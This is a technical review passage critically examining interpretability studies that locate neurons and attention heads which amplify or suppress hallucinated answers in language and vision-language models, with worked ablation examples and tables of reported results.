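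Scoring neurons by their effect on a probability still has a disadvantage for studying hallucination, because it gives much more weight to close questions than to questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a neuron adds 0.7 to the right option's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. If the right option starts at 50%, its probability rises by 17 percentage points, but if it starts at 1%, it rises by only one. With two options, the log-probability difference used for the hallucination advantage changes by 0.7 in both cases.

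Li and colleagues calculated the scores on five example questions per task. For each question they took the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest. They discarded any neuron that was in the high group for one question and the low group for another, then added up each remaining neuron's scores. They took the 100 neurons with the highest totals as the good neurons and the 100 with the lowest as the bad ones.

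Discarding the ambiguous neurons may remove some entropy neurons, which help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right. But the remaining neurons have consistent roles partly because the researchers removed the inconsistent ones. Five questions are also very few for judging whether a role is stable.

### What happens when both groups change

Li and colleagues tested the selected neurons by either setting their activations to zero or doubling them. Zeroing good neurons and doubling bad ones should make the model less accurate, and the opposite changes should make it more accurate. The table gives the change in accuracy as a percentage of the model's original accuracy, averaged over the four tasks.

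| Model | Intended change | Good neurons only | Bad neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | Worse | 42.1 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| LLaMA 2-7B | Better | 14.3 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Worse | 46.0 | 28.9 | 54.2 |
| Baichuan 2-7B | Better | 19.3 | 19.3 | 22.8 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | Worse | 22.8 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA 2-13B | Better | 7.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |

Changing 100 random neurons never moved average accuracy in the intended direction by more than 0.7%. The selected neurons therefore have real effects, and the two groups have opposite effects on these tasks.

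The large falls in accuracy are hard to interpret. The joint intervention lowered LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy to about 28% on three of the tasks, where guessing would give 25%. A model that had lost the ability to do the task and chose answers at random would score about the same. Accuracy fell below chance only on sentiment, from 56% to about 19%. The improvements are better evidence of direction, because arbitrary damage seldom makes a model more accurate. LLaMA 2-7B's accuracy at classifying names rose from 60% to about 75%.

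Li and colleagues argue that the advantage of changing both groups supports their hypothesis of functional antagonism, in which the groups interact. However, their method favors "both" because they reported its best result from eleven settings. Each setting changed 100 neurons in total, with the share of good neurons ranging from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Two of the settings are all good and all bad, so "both" should match the better single group even if mixing the groups never helps.

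Across all three models, four tasks and two directions, "both" gave exactly the same result as one of the single groups in 8 of the 24 comparisons. It changed accuracy more than either single group did in 13. Some of those gains are tiny. For LLaMA 2-7B on names, "both" raised accuracy by 25.6%, compared with 24.4% for good neurons alone, a difference of about two questions out of 300. Picking the best of eleven results on the same questions could easily produce a gain of that size by chance.

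Other gains are much too large for that explanation. For Baichuan 2-7B on names, the joint intervention cut accuracy by 63.6%, while changing good neurons alone cut it by 34.0% and bad neurons alone by 24.4%. Mixing the groups clearly helped there, but it could help without any interaction between them. With a limit of 100 neurons, a mixture can use the 50 strongest neurons from each list, whereas a single group has to include neurons ranked 51 to 100, which will usually be weaker. The mixture would then have a larger effect even if the separate effects simply added together. A better test would change all 100 good neurons and all 100 bad ones and compare the result with the sum of the two separate effects, using a score that can keep falling after the model is reduced to guessing.

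None of the four tasks measures hallucination. The model picks a letter from a list that includes the right answer, while a hallucinating model produces a false claim in its own words. The model also gets no credit for abstaining. In the sentiment task, the fourth option is "Not Sure", which the researchers always count as wrong, so a neuron that makes the model express uncertainty would count as bad. The same neuron might be a useful suppressor in a study of invented answers.

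Some of the neurons may have more to do with multiple-choice questions than with any of the tasks. Li and colleagues identified neurons that appeared in the good or bad groups of more than one task and changed 100 of them. This cut Baichuan 2-7B's average accuracy by 53.0%, compared with 54.2% when they changed neurons chosen separately for each task. The shared neurons might support general language ability, or they might help the model match an answer to its letter.

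### Truth neurons

*Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method more directly related to hallucination. It uses a version of TruthfulQA that gives the model one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. For each unit in the network, the method calculates an integrated-gradients score for the probability of the true answer and subtracts the corresponding score for the false answer.

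Subtracting the two scores shows which answer a unit favours when it affects both. If a unit scores +0.3 for the true answer and +0.1 for the false one, the difference is +0.2, so it favours the true answer even though it makes both more likely. If it scores −0.3 and −0.1, the difference is −0.2, so it favours the false answer even though it makes both less likely. Because gradients subtract like ordinary numbers, the difference equals a single score for *p*(true) − *p*(false). A unit with a positive difference is therefore a candidate suppressor of the false answer. Li, Cao and colleagues kept only those units, so their method as published does not produce a list of amplifiers.

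They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly, reasoning that a model that fails a question may lack the knowledge they wanted to trace. The selected units therefore supported the correct answer on questions the model already got right. This selection could miss a suppressor that becomes active mainly when the model is about to give a false answer.

Next they looked for units that mattered across many questions. A unit qualified if it reached a set percentage of each question's highest score on at least 40% of questions. They selected units using half of the data and used the other half to test whether each unit's average difference was above zero. The search included attention modules as well as feedforward layers, so some "truth neurons" may not be neurons in the sense used here.

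The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA before and after the researchers set these units to zero and, for comparison, after they did the same to an equal number of random units. The last two columns give the change in percentage points on TriviaQA, also in a two-option format, and on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Units | Before | Truth neurons off | Random units off | TriviaQA | MMLU |
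|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 58.6 | 65.9 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 49.9 | 55.5 | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 51.4 | −0.6 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 43.3 | 62.1 | −7.7 | −7.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.1 | 50.0 | 58.5 | −11.3 | −0.5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 61.9 | −9.2 | −3.0 |

Switching off the selected units lowered accuracy in all six models, while switching off the random units made almost no difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off only 37 units lowered accuracy by 19 points.

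With two options, though, guessing scores 50%, and four of the models ended within one point of that. OLMo-2-7B was already close to 50% before the experiment. A model that always answered "A" would also score about 50%, because the researchers randomised the order of the options. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50%. That would be expected if it had started choosing the false answers more often than the true ones, but replies in the wrong format could also lower its score.

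The size of the drop also depends on a threshold that the researchers adjusted while watching the result. They started at 20% of the highest score and changed it for each model until performance differed noticeably, while checking that the model could still follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% to 25%. Splitting the data protects the statistical test of each unit but doesn't remove the effect of this tuning on the suppression result.

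Transfer to other benchmarks is better evidence, since the researchers chose the units using TruthfulQA alone. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, but the pattern doesn't fit a general mechanism for truth very well. In OLMo-2-7B, MMLU accuracy dropped from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to guessing, while TriviaQA accuracy barely changed. Mistral-Nemo showed the reverse. All three benchmarks also require the model to choose a letter, so units that connect answers to letters would transfer between them just as truth neurons would. Testing the same units while the model writes its own answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

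### Why one neuron may need two labels

Both methods average a neuron's scores over many questions. This can hide a strong effect in gated neurons, whose activation can be strongly positive in one context and strongly negative in another.

Suppose a neuron's output vector has a dot product of 0.35 with the difference between the false and true answers' unembedding vectors on every question in a test set. Its activation is 2 on half of the questions, where it adds 0.7 to the hallucination advantage, and −2 on the other half, where it subtracts 0.7. Its average score is zero, so it would appear in neither group. NeuronLLM might also discard it as ambiguous, because it could be in the high group for one question and the low group for another.

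Researchers can avoid this by treating the neuron's positive and negative activations, sometimes called its two poles, as separate components. They would average the scores separately for questions with a positive activation and questions with a negative one. In the example, the positive pole is an amplifier and the negative pole is a suppressor. An intervention would also have to treat the poles separately, because setting the neuron to zero on every question removes both, and their effects cancel again.

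Arora and colleagues label neurons in this way. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One important neuron is labelled L23/N8079−, meaning neuron 8079 in layer 23 with a negative activation. They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions by scaling this neuron alone by a factor between 0 and 2. The state is a false answer to these questions, and the neuron's negative activation apparently suppresses it. If the questions had asked for the state, the capital would be the false answer, and the same push towards it would make the neuron an amplifier.

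Splitting neurons into poles removes only one cause of mixed roles. Later layers can still reverse a pole's influence in some contexts, so researchers have to measure each pole's effect.

### Whether neurons are the right units

Even a single pole could combine several unrelated functions. Many researchers have thought that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, which is called superposition. A neuron would then help represent many unrelated concepts, and a label such as "suppressor" would describe an accidental mixture of functions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported evidence in language models of both superposition and neurons with a single clear meaning.

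Concern about superposition led researchers to train sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-describe a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues tested whether this extra step makes explanations more compact. They used a grammar task in which the model has to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", and measured the difference between the two verbs' logits. After ranking the neurons by attribution, they kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. They judged the remaining set, called a circuit, by

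faithfulness = (score with circuit only − score with nothing) / (score of full model − score with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every component has its average activation. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full preference for the right verb. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same ratio should be close to 0. With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to both targets. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

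Circuits built from the individual numbers in a feedforward block's output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. Earlier comparisons had often used those output numbers, which resemble the H-Nodes of Yocam and colleagues more than they resemble neurons. The difference in circuit size is a good reason to look for amplifiers and suppressors among the neurons in the block's hidden layer.

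False answers may depend on thousands of separately learned facts, so they may not have a compact circuit like the one for verb agreement. Even for the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out by hand 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They also kept only neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total of the top five logits. When that total is positive, a neuron that lowers it cannot pass the threshold. Applied to a false answer, this rule would keep neurons that support the answer and exclude those that oppose it, so a search for suppressors must also keep neurons with large negative scores.

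Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader case for neurons in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model. By those estimates, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata argues that many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

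Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports the new explanation that the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, while rounded shapes push it in the opposite direction. Its response to both cats and cars, which is confusing for an object detector, looks fairly simple for a detector of shapes with two opposite poles.

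In 2023, a project that Cammarata led at OpenAI found clear explanations for only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. That figure and the 90% come from different models and methods, and Mowshowitz warns against treating them as a like-for-like improvement. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, with Cammarata now estimating that about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons have one main meaning. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

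IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still appear to mix concepts. According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, because the neuron may do something quite different in combination with others. This matters for single-neuron rankings because a neuron could have little effect when it changes alone but a large one when another neuron changes too.

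Even if Cammarata is right, a neuron with a clear meaning may not have a fixed role. A neuron pole with the single function of promoting the names of large cities would be an amplifier on the question about Australia's capital but not on the one about the 2000 Olympics. And a neuron with several unrelated functions could still push towards the false answer on every question in a test set. Neurons with clear meanings would make it easier to explain why a component acts as an amplifier or suppressor and to predict where its role will change, but researchers would still have to measure that role on each kind of question.

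## Confirming opposite roles by ablation

Ablation tests the role that attribution predicts for each neuron. Researchers remove the candidate amplifiers or suppressors while the model is running and measure the hallucination advantage again. If the labels are right, Sydney's lead over Canberra should shrink without the amplifiers and grow without the suppressors. But the result depends on which value replaces each removed activation.

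### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose neuron B has an activation of 2 on the question about Australia's capital, that this activation lowers Sydney's lead by 0.5, and that the effect is proportional to the activation. With B intact, the lead is 1.0. The table shows the lead under four common ablation methods.

| Method | What replaces B's activation | Example value | B's remaining effect | Sydney's lead |
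|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mean ablation | Its average over a set of questions | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on a randomly chosen question | 3 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| Activation patching | Its activation on a matched question, such as one about Austria's capital | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.4 |

B looks like a strong suppressor under zero ablation, a weak one under mean ablation, and an amplifier under this particular resample.

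Zero is the simplest replacement value for an ablated activation, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to think it is neutral for a component. If a neuron's activation is never near zero on ordinary text, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike anything in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two effects of replacing an activation. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input, while spoofing adds misleading information through the replacement value.

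They estimated the size of the second effect in GPT-2 Small on a standard task, where the model should complete sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to" with "Bob". For each attention head and feedforward block, they searched for the constant that disturbed the model's predictions least. A constant carries no information about the sentence, so any extra disturbance from the other methods must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11% as much disturbance as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. A large effect under zero ablation may therefore have little to do with a component's normal function. However, these figures count any change from the original predictions, so they don't show how often spoofing would make a suppressor look like an amplifier.

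Setting a neuron to zero does less harm when its average activation is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on grammar tasks. In Llama, Mistral and three other models, where the units' average activations were very near zero, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where many averages were well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

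Mean ablation usually keeps the activation closer to its normal range than zero ablation does, but it removes less. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the variation. The choice of reference questions therefore matters, because any information that stays constant across them survives the ablation, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. The average can also be a value the neuron never takes, such as zero for a gated neuron that is always either strongly positive or strongly negative.

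Resampling replaces a neuron's value with one it takes on another question, so it can add information about that question. In the example, one unlucky draw reversed B's apparent role, so researchers should average over many draws. Resampling can also disrupt a model more than other kinds of ablation. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) replaced half of the units inside Mistral 7B's attention heads. These units are not neurons in the sense used here. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation, and between 18% and 27% with resampling. The replacement activations came from random or machine-generated text, so activations from questions of the same kind would probably do less damage.

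Activation patching takes the replacement activation from a matched input. If two questions differ only in whether they contain a false premise, swapping one neuron's activation between them isolates its response to the premise. The result can depend on whether the activation is moved from the normal input into a run on the altered input, or the reverse. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tried both on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using the same kind of sentence about Alice and Bob. Restoring one head in the altered run raised the right name's lead by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Disrupting the same head in the normal run lowered the lead by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. The two swaps measure the head's effect with the rest of the network in different states.

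Patching can also disagree with ablation. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applied patching and zero ablation to the same sites in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the effects differed substantially in all five cases. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of one change, some of which fall outside the component's normal range. A researcher could therefore test neuron B with several replacement activations between 0 and 2. If Sydney's lead rose steadily as the activation fell, the case for calling B a suppressor would be stronger.

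### Removing neither group, one group or both

Separate ablations can show that one group raises the hallucination advantage and another lowers it. They can't show whether the groups affect each other. For that, researchers need to measure the hallucination advantage, *L*, in four conditions: with nothing removed, with the amplifiers removed, with the suppressors removed, and with both removed. They can then calculate an interaction score:

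interaction = *L*(both) − *L*(amplifiers) − *L*(suppressors) + *L*(base)

The word in brackets names the neurons that have been removed, so *L*(amplifiers) is the hallucination advantage without the amplifiers. In the table, neuron A is the only amplifier and neuron B is the only suppressor. The first column of numbers is for the case where neither affects the other. The second is for the case where removing A weakens B, so that B lowers Sydney's lead by 0.2 instead of 0.5.

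| Condition | A and B independent | B weaker without A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Amplifier removed | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Suppressor removed | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both removed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interaction score | 0 | −0.3 |

The joint condition has to remove all the neurons in both groups. NeuronLLM's joint intervention kept the total at 100 neurons, so its result can't be used for this condition.

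A score of −0.3 means that removing B raises Sydney's lead by 0.3 less when A is already gone (0.2 instead of 0.5). Equivalently, removing A lowers the lead by 0.4 when B is present and by 0.7 when B is absent. Both descriptions fit the same four measurements, so the score can't show which neuron responds to the other. The order of the layers helps show which one does, because a neuron can respond only to what earlier layers have computed. If B comes after A, a researcher can remove A while holding B at its original activation. If Sydney's lead then falls to 0.3, B's response to A's absence explains the whole interaction.

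Averages can also hide interactions. If removing A weakens B's effect on half the questions and strengthens it on the other half, the average score may be zero, so researchers should also look at the scores for individual questions. Counting false answers instead of measuring *L* would hide even more. For example, removing A leaves Sydney ahead by 0.3 in one column of the table and 0.6 in the other, but the model answers "Sydney" both times.

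All four conditions need random controls, since removing any group of neurons disturbs the model. Each random group should have as many neurons as the group it replaces, and the control for the joint condition should be as large as both groups combined. Ideally, the random neurons should also come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size. A random group from early layers with small outputs might have no effect just because it adds little to the residual stream. Drawing random groups many times gives a range of interaction scores to compare with the real one.

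Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They removed three GPT-2 Small heads that promote the right name and looked for heads whose effects grew as a result. This growth identified eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94. For comparison, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task, and how far their removal moved the model's output. Removing these sets gave an AUROC of about 0.40, which is no better than guessing. The backup heads' response therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on how much the removal disturbed the model.

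### Interactions caused by normalisation

Two neurons can have a nonzero interaction score even if neither changes its activation in response to the other, because the normalisation step rescales all components together. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that removing one component usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining component has a larger effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) confirms that the divisor shrinks when researchers ablate attention heads.

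Suppose that removing A reduces the divisor by a fifth and removing B leaves it unchanged. Without A, Sydney's lead would be 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Without B it would be 1.5, and without both it would be 0.8/0.8, or 1.0. The interaction score is then 1.0 − 0.375 − 1.5 + 1.0, or +0.125. Removing A increases B's effect on the lead from 0.5 to 0.625, even though B's output vector and activation stay the same.

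To check for this, researchers can record the divisors from the intact run and use them in all four conditions. This includes the divisors applied before each attention and feedforward block, because fixing only the last one would leave the earlier ones free to change what later neurons compute. Any interaction that remains must have another cause. Fixing the divisors would also remove the effect of entropy neurons, so it makes sense to report results with the divisors both fixed and free.

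### An interaction measured in GPT-2

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) applied the four conditions to two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, again with sentences about Alice and Bob. Three heads promote the right name, Bob, and two suppress it. The experiment used 128 pairs of names in eight sentence patterns and measured Bob's lead over Alice. With mean ablation, removing the promoting heads lowered the lead by 0.304, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 2.270, and removing both raised it by 0.136. With Bob's lead in place of *L*, the interaction score is 0.136 + 0.304 − 2.270, or −1.830.

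This is a much larger version of the −0.3 in the Sydney example. The suppressing heads reduce Bob's lead by 2.27 when the promoting heads are present but only by 0.44 when they are absent. According to Erramilli, the suppressing heads act against a name that other heads are already writing, so they have much less to suppress without the promoting heads. Shrinking divisors are probably not the cause, because they would make the suppressing heads' effect larger after the first removal.

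Zero ablation gave a similar interaction score, −1.681, but reversed the apparent effect of the promoting heads. The zero-ablation figures imply that removing these heads raised Bob's lead by about 0.12, whereas mean ablation lowered it. A researcher who used only zero ablation might have put them in the wrong group.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a role can reverse for another reason. One of the two suppressing heads lowered the right name's lead by 1.25 in the intact model but raised it by 0.27 after the researchers disrupted the promoting heads. The head was therefore a suppressor only while the promoting heads were working. In both experiments, suppressors worked against a correct answer, so a negative interaction score is not evidence that they recognise falsehoods.

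### Driving and resisting heads in vision-language models

Jiang and colleagues ran the closest test of opposing groups in hallucination itself. They studied attention heads, not neurons, in five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that take both images and text: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.

The researchers ran each model twice on the same picture. The question in the conflict run presupposed an object that was not there, while the question in the clean run did not. They then repeated the conflict run with one head's activation taken from the clean run. The head's importance is

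importance = average of [*L*(conflict run) − *L*(conflict run with the head's clean activation)]

where the average covers 256 examples. If the swap lowers *L* from 1.0 to 0.6, the head scores +0.4 on that example. Heads with positive averages are driving heads, and those with negative averages are resisting heads. The comparison isolates each head's response to the false premise, so a head that favours the false answer equally in both runs scores zero.

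In all five models, the driving scores added up to more than the resisting scores, by a factor of 1.51 on average. The resisting weight was more concentrated, with the five strongest resisting heads holding 27.2% of it, while the five strongest driving heads held 14.0% of the driving weight. These averages suggest that the top five resisting heads slightly outweigh the top five driving heads, and that the driving total is larger because there are many more moderately strong driving heads.

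These totals add up scores from swapping one head at a time, so they may not match the effect of changing many heads together. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disrupting 26 important heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, while disrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The factor of 1.51 therefore does not directly measure the strength of the two groups' effects when they act together.

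Jiang and colleagues next set groups of heads to zero while the models wrote answers to 500 new questions. Removing driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in every model, and removing resisting heads raised it. Removing both gave a rate in between, often close to the original rate or above it. Removing random heads changed the rate little, averaged over five draws. The signs stayed opposite on new questions and with a different kind of ablation, which is good evidence that the two groups have opposing effects.

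The experiment resembles the four-condition test but can't provide an interaction score, because it measured how often the models hallucinated rather than the hallucination advantage, and because the groups changed size between conditions. The joint condition removed the 30 strongest heads of each kind, but the driving-only condition removed 47 heads in InternVL3, 50 in LLaVA-NeXT and 64 in LLaVA. The random groups matched the driving-only condition in size, so in most of the models the joint condition had no random control of its own size. Jiang and colleagues used zero ablation because replacing activations with their averages made the models' writing unstable, so it is unclear how much of each effect depends on the replacement value.

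The researchers identified the driving heads using questions about missing objects, but removing these heads also reduced errors on other false premises, where the question gave an object the wrong attribute or described the wrong relation between objects. The reductions ranged from 3 percentage points in Qwen3-VL to 32 in LLaVA-NeXT. This suggests that the heads make a model follow the question's wording in general, which would help whenever the wording is right.

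### MACI and its costs

Jiang and colleagues therefore designed MACI, a method that switches off the driving heads only when it detects a conflict between the question and the picture. After the model has read the whole prompt, MACI averages the activations of 40 resisting heads, and a probe estimates from this average whether there is a conflict. If the estimate passes a threshold, MACI sets the driving heads to zero.

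The table gives the hallucination rate on questions with a false premise and the accuracy on matching questions without one, both in percent.

| Model | Hallucination, unmodified | Driving heads always off | MACI | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
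| InternVL3 | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

MACI reduced hallucination more than four existing methods did in every model. It lowered accuracy by less than 2 points in three models, but by 4.7 points in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector may have raised false alarms in those two models, or that their driving heads may be more involved in processing unrelated to conflicts. Even with MACI, LLaVA followed the false premise about two-thirds of the time.

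The measured loss in accuracy also depends on which model judges the answers. The table uses DeepSeek-V3.2. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, LLaVA lost only 1.5 points, but the loss rose from 0.1 to 2.2 points in Qwen3-VL and from 1.9 to 3.0 in LLaVA-NeXT. Hallucination fell by similar amounts with both judges.

The detector uses the resisting heads' activity to identify a conflict, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95, but Jiang and colleagues report that the driving heads' activity works about as well. Information about the conflict is therefore not specific to the heads that oppose the false answer, so the detector's accuracy does not support the immune analogy. The researchers based the detector on the resisting heads to keep detection separate from the heads that MACI switches off. MACI's success shows that weakening the driving heads helps, but MACI never strengthens the resisting heads,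 so the effect of doing that is untested.

All of these results concern attention heads in multimodal models. These heads can move information from both the question and the picture to the answer, so it's natural that some carry the question's wording and others carry visual evidence. Neurons in a text-only model receive no visual evidence when the model is asked to name a capital city. They may still form opposing groups, but testing that requires a separate experiment.

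### Grounding pathways and the idea of a defence

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, also describe two opposing groups of components in five vision-language models, but each component is much larger than a single neuron. It is the whole attention part or the whole feedforward part of a layer. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. The absent objects were things that often appear alongside the objects shown, and a "yes" about an absent object counted as a hallucination.

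To find the groups, they added enough noise to the picture's internal representation that the models could only guess. They then restored one component's original output and measured how much the right answer's score recovered. Components that helped more on questions the model had answered correctly form what they call the visual grounding pathway, while those with larger effects on questions where the model had hallucinated form the hallucination pathway.

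Liu and colleagues tested the hallucination pathway by scaling down its outputs, usually to half or a quarter of their normal size. In LLaVA, they scaled only the ten strongest components. The hallucination rate fell in all five models, by 40% in LLaVA and 76% in Llama-3.2-Vision, while accuracy fell by no more than 2 points. Scaling down random components in three of the models raised the hallucination rate by 7 points in Llama-3.2-Vision and slightly in the other two.

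Accuracy changed little because the models also recognised fewer of the objects that were present. Half of the questions in this benchmark are about objects in the picture, so the recognition rate can be calculated from overall accuracy and the rate of false "yes" answers. In Llama-3.2-Vision, false "yes" answers about absent objects fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, but overall accuracy moved only from 84.8% to 84.6%. Correct "yes" answers about present objects must therefore have fallen from about 88% to 74%. The same calculation gives a loss in every model, and each loss is at least as large as the reduction in false "yes" answers. Making the models more inclined to answer "no" would produce this pattern. The hallucination pathway may therefore amplify hallucination on questions about absent objects and suppress false "no" answers on questions about present ones.

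Removing the grounding pathway had a much larger effect. When Liu and colleagues set its outputs to zero, every model's accuracy fell from 81–89% to 50 or 51%, which is what guessing would achieve. They present this as evidence that the two pathways do different jobs. It also shows that the models need the grounding pathway to do the task at all.

Removing the grounding pathway cut the rate of false "yes" answers to zero in four of the five models, because they answered "no" to everything. These models had lost the ability to use the picture, so their lower hallucination rate was not an improvement. Only InternVL3-8B hallucinated more, with its rate rising from 20% to 48%. The ablation therefore does not show that the pathway defends against hallucination, since removing a defense should have produced more false "yes" answers in the other four models too.

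The pathway doesn't consistently oppose false answers in the intact models either. On questions the models answered correctly, 61% to 83% of the measured effects of individual grounding components favoured the right answer. On questions where the models hallucinated, only 21% to 33% did, and on average the components favoured the false answer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the grounding components had come to carry the model's mistaken answer. But the test makes this reversal likely, because it restores activity from a run that ended in the wrong answer. Any component that helps carry the model's decision to the output would tend to support whichever answer the model gave.

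A group is more plausibly a defence if removing it causes more false answers but leaves accuracy about the same on questions that don't invite them. Removing Jiang and colleagues' resisting heads raised the hallucination rate in all five models. The results for that ablation don't include accuracy on questions without a false premise, so the heads could instead help the models use pictures in general.

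## Checking that the groups are not an accident of selection

Ablation shows what happens when researchers change one group of neurons, but not whether changing a different group would have the same result. This is especially a concern for groups chosen by a probe, because slightly different training questions can produce a noticeably different list of neurons.

Studies of hallucination neurons often fail to distinguish three claims: that the neurons' activity predicts false answers (detection), that the signal is in these neurons and not equally in many others (localisation), and that changing the neurons changes how often the model gives false answers (control). The first can be true of a group of neurons even if the other two are false.

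### Why an L1 probe chooses arbitrarily

Suppose two neurons, D and E, have identical CETT values on every training question, and the probe predicts best when their weights add up to 2. Weights of 2 and 0 then predict as well as 1 and 1, or 0 and 2. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2 in all three cases, so nothing favours D over E. An L2 penalty is the sum of their squares, which is 4 for weights of 2 and 0 but only 2 for 1 and 1, so it favours equal weights.

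Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proved both results for linear regression, and the same reasoning applies to the logistic regression in the H-Neurons probe. Their method, the elastic net, combines both penalties. It can still drop useless predictors, but it tends to keep or drop correlated ones together.

Real neurons are seldom identical, but if two are highly correlated, the one that happens to fit the training questions slightly better gets most of the weight, and the other then adds little. *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a version of this for two equally good, slightly noisy measurements of the same hidden cause. L1 regression tends to pick either one with equal probability, and the next predictor it adds is not the second measurement. Statisticians are still developing remedies. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie,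 Zhu and Muller, 2025), for example, varies the penalty between predictors using a ranking that allows for correlation.

An arbitrary choice between D and E is harmless if the only aim is prediction, but it could seriously mislead a search for amplifiers and suppressors, because CETT ignores direction. D and E might both become more active on the same difficult questions, while D pushes the model towards Sydney and E pushes it towards Canberra. A probe trained on one sample of questions could select D, and a probe trained on another could select E. The two probes would be equally accurate, but ablating D would have the opposite effect to ablating E.

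### Five diagnostics for the H-Neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues propose five checks for this kind of problem. They tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open. They largely followed Gao and colleagues' procedure, but kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones and counted refusals as wrong answers.

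Detection still worked, with four to nine neurons in Gemma giving an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. The paper describes some of these results as exceeding the original ones, but it compares AUROC's margin over 0.5 with the original study's margin in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity.

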